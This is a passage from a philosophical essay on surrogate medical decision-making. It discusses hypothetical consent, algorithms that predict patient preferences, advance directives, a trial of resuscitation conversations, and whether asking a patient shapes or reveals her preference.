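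Enoch also considers a committed Christian Scientist who, faced with death, would have given in and asked for blood. A program that predicted the patient's answer would recommend the transfusion, while one that identified his commitments would recommend against it. Enoch is unsure what the doctors should do, but suspects that both the answer and the commitments matter.

His account explains the painting well. The owner refuses on Wednesday, the decision is his, and what he would have said on Monday is irrelevant. The account gives the neighbour less of a defence than one might expect. Lending a bicycle is unlikely to involve anyone's deep commitments, so he mainly ignored the right of the bicycle's owner to decide, and the fact that she would have said yes cannot make up for that.

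A patient with no settled view raises a similar problem. Suppose a program correctly forecasts that she would accept a ventilator if a doctor described her chances of survival, but refuse it if he described her chances of death. If neither answer would come from her commitments, neither choice would alienate her from her values. The forecast may be accurate and still give her doctors no reason of the kind Enoch defends.

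### Reasons that do not carry over

Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, ask whether the usual reasons for letting people make their own choices also support following the choices they would have made. People often enjoy deciding for themselves, but an unconscious patient does not experience that pleasure. Making choices helps children learn to run their own lives, but a patient in a permanent vegetative state will not learn from her surrogate's decision. People take responsibility for what they choose, but here the surrogate is responsible. The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that competent people have the authority to demand that others respect their choices, but an unconscious patient is not making that demand.

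Another reason to follow people's answers is that they usually know best what is good for them. When a patient cannot answer, somebody else has to work out what she would say, and may be no better at that than at judging her interests directly. Broström and Johansson admit that this difficulty is practical. It therefore counts less against an accurate program than against a relative who guesses, provided the program predicts what she would say in good conditions for deciding, which the usual rule does not specify. But her predicted answer would then be useful as evidence of what is good for her, whether or not it had anything to do with a right to decide.

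Perhaps deciding for oneself is valuable in itself, and following a hypothetical decision preserves some of that value. Broström and Johansson reply with the case of a competent patient whose doctor does what he thinks she would have chosen, without asking her. They argue that he is being paternalistic, even if he guesses correctly, and not showing her a weaker form of respect. They also point out that a small change can destroy something's value completely, as when a person sings slightly out of tune.

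As they intend, this shifts the burden of proof without settling the matter. They also set aside the idea that autonomy means living by one's deepest values, an idea close to what Enoch calls nonalienation. The two accounts are therefore more compatible than they look. Neither treats a hypothetical choice as an exercise of the right to decide, and Enoch offers a different reason to care about hypothetical choices.

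One alternative is respect for the patient, which is Broström's reason for asking what she would have decided. He and Johansson compare this to mourners choosing the hymn a dead man would have picked. The mourners do it to honour him, not because the dead have a right to govern themselves. If the aim is to honour the patient, it might be enough to avoid decisions she would never have made. This standard is much easier to meet if she was undecided, because it does not require her to have had exactly one answer.

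### Directives and predictions

If a hypothetical choice is not an exercise of the right to decide, an advance directive differs from a prediction because signing one is an actual choice. Funer and Hempeler quote Buchanan and Brock's claim that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A performative statement carries out the act it names, as when someone resigns by saying "I resign". Likewise, a woman who signs a directive refusing a ventilator refuses it in advance and also leaves evidence of what she wants.

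Funer and Hempeler use this to argue against relying on predictors. On the usual ranking, surrogates should first follow what the patient said she wanted, then what they can infer about her wishes, and only then her best interests. A predictor can improve only the inference. They think a directive is better because it is more direct evidence and expresses a deliberate choice, so they would like developers to put more effort into digital tools that help people plan their care.

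Research on constructed preferences affects these two reasons differently. In Halpern's trials, many patients' goals depended on which box was already ticked, so their directives were weaker evidence of any earlier view. But a woman who had no view until she read the form can still make a decision by signing it. Her refusal need not reflect an earlier preference, but it must be deliberate, and leaving a ticked box alone may not always meet that condition.

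Some proposals would give predictions a role close to that of consent. Funer and Hempeler describe an "autonomy algorithm", proposed by Lamanna and Byrne, that would use health records and social media to estimate how likely a patient was to consent to a treatment. If it performed well, one suggestion is to give it authority over the decision, ahead of the family, when a patient has no legally authorised surrogate. Rid and Wendler considered more limited roles for their predictor. It could inform discussion, serve as a weak default that a surrogate could override by objecting, or serve as a strong default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values could override.

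Earp and colleagues agree that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences. But they reply, in a passage that Funer and Hempeler quote, that respect for autonomy in healthcare "exists on a spectrum". Following a good prediction may respect a patient less than following her directive would, but more than ignoring what she was like. Funer and Hempeler already accept that predictors may help when there is no directive, so this reply would be stronger against someone who thought predictors were worthless. The two sides disagree partly about priorities, since making predictions accurate enough could take more work than persuading more people to write directives.

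The spectrum makes sense for nonalienation, because a treatment can fit someone's values more or less closely. It makes less sense for the act of deciding. Doctors may learn more from a 95% forecast than from a 70% one about what the patient would accept, but she has not decided in either case.

That is less troubling when she is unconscious and the treatment cannot wait, because the doctors are not bypassing a decision she could make. They can use the forecast as evidence of what she values and take responsibility for the decision themselves. If she is likely to wake tomorrow and the treatment can wait until then, they are like the neighbour, who could have phoned the owner at work.

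## Asking about resuscitation: whether the answer is found or made

When a patient is awake, her doctors can ask what she wants instead of predicting it. Many hospitals do this at admission, in a "code status" discussion about whether staff should try to restart her heart if it stops. But a Swiss trial found that the answer depends partly on how the doctor conducts the conversation, so asking may help shape the patient's view as well as reveal it.

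### Two versions of one conversation

Becker, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making in Code Status Discussions*, randomly assigned 206 junior doctors at six teaching hospitals to two groups. The doctors discussed resuscitation with 2,663 patients, whose average age was 68. The researchers excluded patients with dementia or other cognitive impairment. They also excluded those who were severely frail or had almost no chance of a good recovery, to study a choice where either answer could be reasonable.

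One group of doctors attended a one-hour workshop on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient consider the medical evidence together with what the patient values. They practised on a simulated patient, and an instructor sat in on at least three of their real conversations. They used a checklist that prompted them to inform patients and explore their preferences, and they had a graph of realistic outcomes and pictures of one patient receiving CPR and another on a ventilator. The other group attended a one-hour workshop on general communication skills and did not have the checklist, graph or pictures.

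| | New conversation | Usual conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Refused resuscitation | 50.0% | 37.2% |
| Refusal on record at the 30-day follow-up | 48.0% | 36.7% |
| Knowledge of resuscitation (0 to 6) | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Doubt about the decision (0 to 100) | 14.4 | 21.8 |
| Share with a significant level of doubt | 21.3% | 36.7% |
| Pressure felt during the conversation (0 to 10) | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The scores for knowledge, doubt and pressure come from the 1,954 patients who gave an interview afterwards. If the new conversation changed nobody's answer from refusing resuscitation to accepting it, about 37% of patients would refuse it after either conversation, 50% would accept it after either, and 13% would refuse it only after the new one.

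### Which answers were truer

There is a good case for trusting the new conversation more, because patients often overestimate their chances. Becker and colleagues cite figures that fewer than 20 in 100 people whose hearts stop in hospital survive to discharge, and that 40% of survivors have substantial neurological damage. So at most about 12 in 100 leave hospital without such damage. Someone who accepts resuscitation because she thinks it usually works is mistaken about a fact, and correcting her may bring her answer closer to what she wanted. The higher knowledge scores suggest that some patients had such mistakes corrected.

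They do not show that it happened to all 13. The researchers did not record in detail what the doctors said, so the graph, the pictures, the extra time or a doctor's tone of voice could have caused the shift. A picture of someone on a ventilator is informative, but it may also frighten a patient out of a choice she would have made after reading the same facts. Patients felt slightly more pressure in the new conversation, though pressure scores were very low in both groups.

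Lower doubt doesn't show that patients' answers were true either, since persuasion can also reduce doubt. The follow-up figures come from medical records, where an entry can remain simply because nobody asked again, so they don't show that patients stood by their answers. The researchers did not measure regret, and only ten patients underwent a resuscitation attempt in hospital, far too few to compare the results.

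Calling one answer truer also assumes that the patients already had a preference for it to match. The percentages fit three explanations. The 13 patients may have wanted to refuse all along but misunderstood what they were accepting. They may have wanted resuscitation until a doctor talked them out of it. Or they may have had no view until the conversation led them to one.

A better test would be to ask patients beforehand what they wanted and how likely they thought they were to survive, and then show some of them only the graph. If the people who changed their minds were mostly those who had overestimated their chances, misinformation would be the best explanation. But a patient who knows the odds still has to decide whether a small chance of going home is worth the risk of brain damage.

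### Helping without steering

Like Fischhoff, Epstein and Peters (2009) hold in *Beyond Information* that someone facing an unfamiliar choice may have to construct a preference from more basic values. Information alone may not be enough for this, so they think doctors should help. In their example, two well-informed men with prostate cancer face the same options, none supported by strong evidence. One fears that surgery could spread the cancer, and the other wants surgery to get the cancer out.

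Doctors influence such choices whether they intend to or not, for example by mentioning their favourite option first or making it sound moderate. Epstein and Peters warn against influencing the patient unduly, but also against leaving her with a misunderstanding or an incomplete set of options. They therefore reject telling a patient to "go home, think about it, and let me know", which they regard as abandoning her in the name of autonomy.

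Epstein and Peters suggest that doctors ask themselves whether the patient has shown that she understands the options, what they know about her values, whether they have framed the choice in more than one way, and how their own feelings may have biased her. A doctor can also test how firm a preference is by introducing doubt. He might say that a 10% risk seems large to some people and small to others, or tell a patient who dreads a colostomy that most people who have one report a good quality of life. This may make her less certain, at least for a while, so Epstein and Peters deny that doubt is a sign of a bad decision. That is another reason not to rank the Swiss conversations by their doubt scores.

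The remark about colostomies is true and relevant, and it corrects a common error, but it also pushes the patient towards accepting the operation. A doctor who says such things only to patients who are about to refuse is steering them, even if everything he says is accurate. He would be helping if he questioned a hasty yes just as readily. Epstein and Peters admit that neither researchers nor ethicists had yet explained how a doctor could tell good construction from bad, and they offer their suggestions as untested.

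### Making up one's mind

Suppose Marta, who is 74 and has heart failure, has never thought about resuscitation. On Tuesday a doctor asks whether she would want it and explains the odds. She thinks about the great-grandchild due in spring and about the months her brother spent on a ventilator, and after twenty minutes she says no.

The doctor's question clearly had an effect, since Marta would not have thought about any of this on Tuesday without it. A stronger claim is that her answering was constitutive, meaning that it was part of what made it true that she did not want resuscitation. A jury's vote is constitutive in this sense. The judge causes the vote by sending the jurors out to deliberate, but the vote itself makes the verdict guilty, and no verdict existed before it. A legal rule gives the vote this power, and no such rule applies to Marta's thoughts, so the claim about her needs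 a separate argument.

The philosopher Richard Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, distinguishes two kinds of question people ask about their own minds. Answering a theoretical question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", means discovering something already there, while answering a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", means making a decision. Someone who wonders whether she believes it will rain will normally look at the sky rather than into herself. Moran calls this transparency, because she answers a question about her mind by considering a question about the world.

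Marta does the same. When asked whether she wants resuscitation, she thinks about broken ribs, ventilators and the baby. She does not search her memory for a preference or need to observe her own behaviour to know what she has concluded. This also explains why the doctor should take her word for it. The philosopher Victoria McGeer calls this authority "maker's knowledge", meaning that a person can say what her attitude is because she is the one who makes it so.

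Jane Heal objected that "to a considerable extent we have our minds formed for us" by factors beyond our control. In his *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004), Moran agrees that people form most of their attitudes without deliberating. He claims only that they can sometimes reach a conclusion by weighing reasons, a capacity he calls "partial, fragile, and imperfect". This claim is enough for Marta's case, but it would not support a general claim that nobody has preferences until someone asks.

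Transparency does not prove that Marta had no earlier view, either. A man who decided years ago to refuse resuscitation may also answer by going over his reasons again. Moran's account explains how someone without a view can form one by answering, but whether a particular patient already had one depends on her history.

### Putting a fear into words

Charles Taylor, in *Self-interpreting animals* (online edition 2012), starts from the idea that human beings interpret themselves. Taylor argues that the words people find for a feeling can help shape it, so the feeling is not fixed before they describe it. For example, someone who comes to see that her guilt was unfounded usually stops feeling quite the same guilt.

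At the start of the conversation, Marta might say that she is afraid of dying. As she talks about her brother, she realises that death troubles her less than lying for months where nobody can reach her. Her vague dread has become a fear of something specific, and she now has a reason to refuse a treatment that could lead to it. On Taylor's view, she has both described her feeling and changed it.

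Repeating the doctor's phrase would not change how Marta feels unless she accepted it as true. Moran adds that the change involves deliberation as well as theorising about one's state of mind. Marta is working out what there is to fear as well as what she fears. People can also misdescribe how they feel, and Marta would not become calm by calling herself calm while her hands shook.

Taylor's point gives doctors a reason to choose their words carefully. A doctor who offers Marta the phrase "being kept alive by machines" may help her name her fear or give her one she did not have. Calling her a fighter may have the opposite effect. It would be safer to let her try several descriptions and say which fits.

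### When neither option is better

Marta might understand the facts and her own fears perfectly and still find neither option better. Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* (2017) that some options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. One of her examples compares severe pain for a week with a moderate headache for a year. A person may judge that neither hurts less overall. If the two were exactly equal, shortening the headache by a few days would make it the better option. But the person might still be unable to say that the shorter headache was better than the week of severe pain, so the two were not equal to begin with.

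Chang denies that ignorance always explains such cases, because people have authority over questions such as which of two pains is worse for them. She proposes that a person whose reasons are on a par can create a new reason by committing herself to something. If Marta commits herself to the aim of a peaceful death, that aim can give her more reason to refuse resuscitation than to accept it. Before that commitment, she did not have more reason to do either. She could also drift, by taking whichever option is easiest or pleases her family. Chang regards drifting as rational too, but a drifter has not committed herself to either option. Some of the patients who left a pre-ticked box unchanged on their advance directives may have drifted in this sense.

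The idea that people can create reasons by an act of will is controversial, and Chang grants in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that such powers seem mysterious. A sceptic could say that Marta simply picks an option and then feels loyal to it, much as people come to prefer the art print they chose. Chang's argument about small improvements does not refute the sceptic, because it shows only that the options were not equal. But the sceptic also accepts that Marta's prior reasons did not settle the matter. This matters for prediction because a program given all of those reasons still could not identify a preference for refusing.

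Chang also holds that a person makes a commitment alone, and that nobody else needs to recognise it. Marta could have made hers on the bus to the hospital. So neither Chang's account nor Moran's implies that the doctor's question constitutes anything. Marta's making up her mind can be constitutive, and the question is one of many things that might cause her to do it.

### Monday's forecast and Tuesday's answer

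Suppose a program predicts on Monday that Marta would refuse resuscitation if a doctor asked her. On Tuesday a doctor asks, and she refuses. The program was right about her answer, but this does not show that she was already against resuscitation on Monday.

Someone who accepts only the causal claim can describe her preference on Monday in more than one way. Perhaps she weakly preferred resuscitation and the conversation reversed that preference, as questions reversed some people's behaviour in the laboratory. Perhaps she was already against it and the conversation made her surer. If she formed her preference only when she made up her mind, both descriptions are wrong. In that case, it was true on Monday that she would refuse resuscitation if someone asked her in that way, but she did not yet have a preference that the forecast could be about.

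The difference would matter if her heart stopped ten minutes into Tuesday's conversation, while she was still weighing the baby against the ventilator. If only the causal claim is true, the staff might reasonably look for signs of which preference she held at that moment. If the constitutive claim is true, they know what she was weighing, but there is no decision for them to discover, so they would have to act on the hospital's default or on their own judgement of her interests.

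The constitutive claim also explains why a conversation differs from a drug that produces the same answer. If Marta refused because she had weighed the odds, she would reconsider on learning that the doctor had misread the graph and that her chances were five times better. If she refused because a sedative had made her gloomy, she might still be reluctant after the correction and be unable to say why. She would have learned something about her state of mind without having made a decision.

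### Wrong answers, old convictions and predictable decisions

Marta could say no without meaning it. She may want to spare her son, who is sitting by the bed, visibly exhausted. She may also think that CPR means a breathing tube for life. If saying no were enough to make it true that she wanted to refuse, she could never answer wrongly. The claim must therefore be that her conclusion makes it true, and that she can report this conclusion well or badly. Even if she sincerely decides against resuscitation at noon, she might lie awake that night wanting it, much as a person with a phobia stays afraid of something she knows is harmless. In that case she is divided, and the doctor should treat Tuesday's answer with some caution.

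These concessions make the claim more plausible but narrower. They imply that an answer can accurately or inaccurately report a decision made moments before. If so, it can also accurately report one made years before. A man who watched his father survive a cardiac arrest with severe brain damage, and has told his children ever since that he would refuse CPR, is reporting a conviction. He could reconsider it, but until he does, a program that predicts his refusal is right about something he already holds. The Swiss figures do not show how many patients were like him. The 87 in 100 who would have given the same answer after either conversation may include many who formed their view on the spot.

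Another objection is that Marta's decision may be predictable. Her daughter might be completely confident on Monday that Marta will refuse. But a reporter who has sat through a trial may know just as well that the jury will convict, and the defendant is still not guilty in law until it does. People can predict Marta's decision from facts that already exist on Monday, such as what she values and how she tends to reason. Those facts may be good evidence of which treatment would suit her, but they are not her decision.

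This reply works less well when the reasoning is trivial. Someone who hates pain and has no competing concern hardly needs to deliberate for it to be true that she would prefer an anaesthetic. The constitutive claim is most convincing when, as in Marta's case, a person's values conflict and she has never weighed them against each other.

### Telling her the forecast first

Before Marta answers, a doctor with access to the program might tell her that it gives an 80% chance she will refuse. This information could help her decide. If the program's explanation includes the fact that she once wrote to a friend about her brother's months on the ventilator, it may remind her of something she would have wanted to consider.

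She could also adopt the forecast as her answer. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop, and who is torn between being realistic about his weakness and being answerable for what he does. If he studies himself as an outsider would, his record suggests that he will probably gamble again by the weekend. But he cannot decide whether to gamble by calculating how likely he is to do it, because his resolution lasts only as long as he stands by it. Likewise, if Marta says "The computer thinks I'd refuse, so put down no", she has answered the theoretical question of what she would choose, but not the deliberative question of what to choose.

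Announcing forecasts also makes it harder to check them. Suppose that 60% of patients like Marta would refuse if they heard no forecast. Suppose also that a share *s* of those who hear one are swayed by it completely, and refuse with exactly the probability *q* that the program announces, while the others ignore it. The share who refuse is then

(1 − *s*) × 0.6 + *s* × *q*.

If a quarter of patients are swayed and the program announces 80%, 65% will refuse. The forecast is still too high, but it looks more accurate than it would have if nobody had heard it. If all the patients are swayed, the share who refuse equals *q*, so a program that announced 80% and one that announced 30% would both be perfectly calibrated. Real patients will not follow a number so exactly, but those with no view of their own are probably the most likely to be swayed. For these patients, the program could only predict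 the answer they would give, because they had no existing preference.

The doctor should therefore normally ask first and show the forecast afterwards. If Marta's answer differs from the forecast, he can ask her whether the forecast reflects something she forgot or whether she sees things differently now. Such a conversation might have explained the nine reversals in the Singapore study. Some patients may find it so hard to begin that a forecast would help. For them, the doctor could present the considerations on both sides without the percentage.

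### When a question may shape the answer

Nobody can ask Marta about resuscitation without choosing words, facts and a time of day, all of which can influence her answer. If influence alone made an answer illegitimate, no patient could give a legitimate one. How the influence works matters more. Marta can weigh the outcome graph, ask where its figures come from, or decide that they matter less to her than the baby. A doctor's sigh when she leans towards yes may change her answer just as much without giving her anything to consider.

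After she has answered, the doctor could check for influence by telling her that patients who have this kind of conversation refuse more often than others, and asking whether that makes her want to reconsider. He could also describe the outcomes in the opposite wording. If she says the pictures upset her and she would like to reconsider, the conversation had steered her. If she says they showed her what she would be agreeing to, she has a reason to keep her answer. Like the phone call in the advance directive trial, this check would be a stronger test if it came before the doctor wrote anything on her chart.

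The doctor must also be willing to accept either answer, or none. If Marta says she doesn't know yet, he should explain that the staff will attempt resuscitation in the meantime, if that is the hospital's default, and he should come back the next day instead of pressing her to decide.

Two fair conversations about resuscitation could end differently. One doctor might begin by asking Marta what she hopes to live for, and another by asking what she most wants to avoid. Both might give her accurate figures and plenty of time, yet she might accept resuscitation after the first conversation and refuse it after the second. If she has only the second conversation, her refusal is still her own, even though she would have accepted after the first, and the staff should follow it unless she changes her mind.
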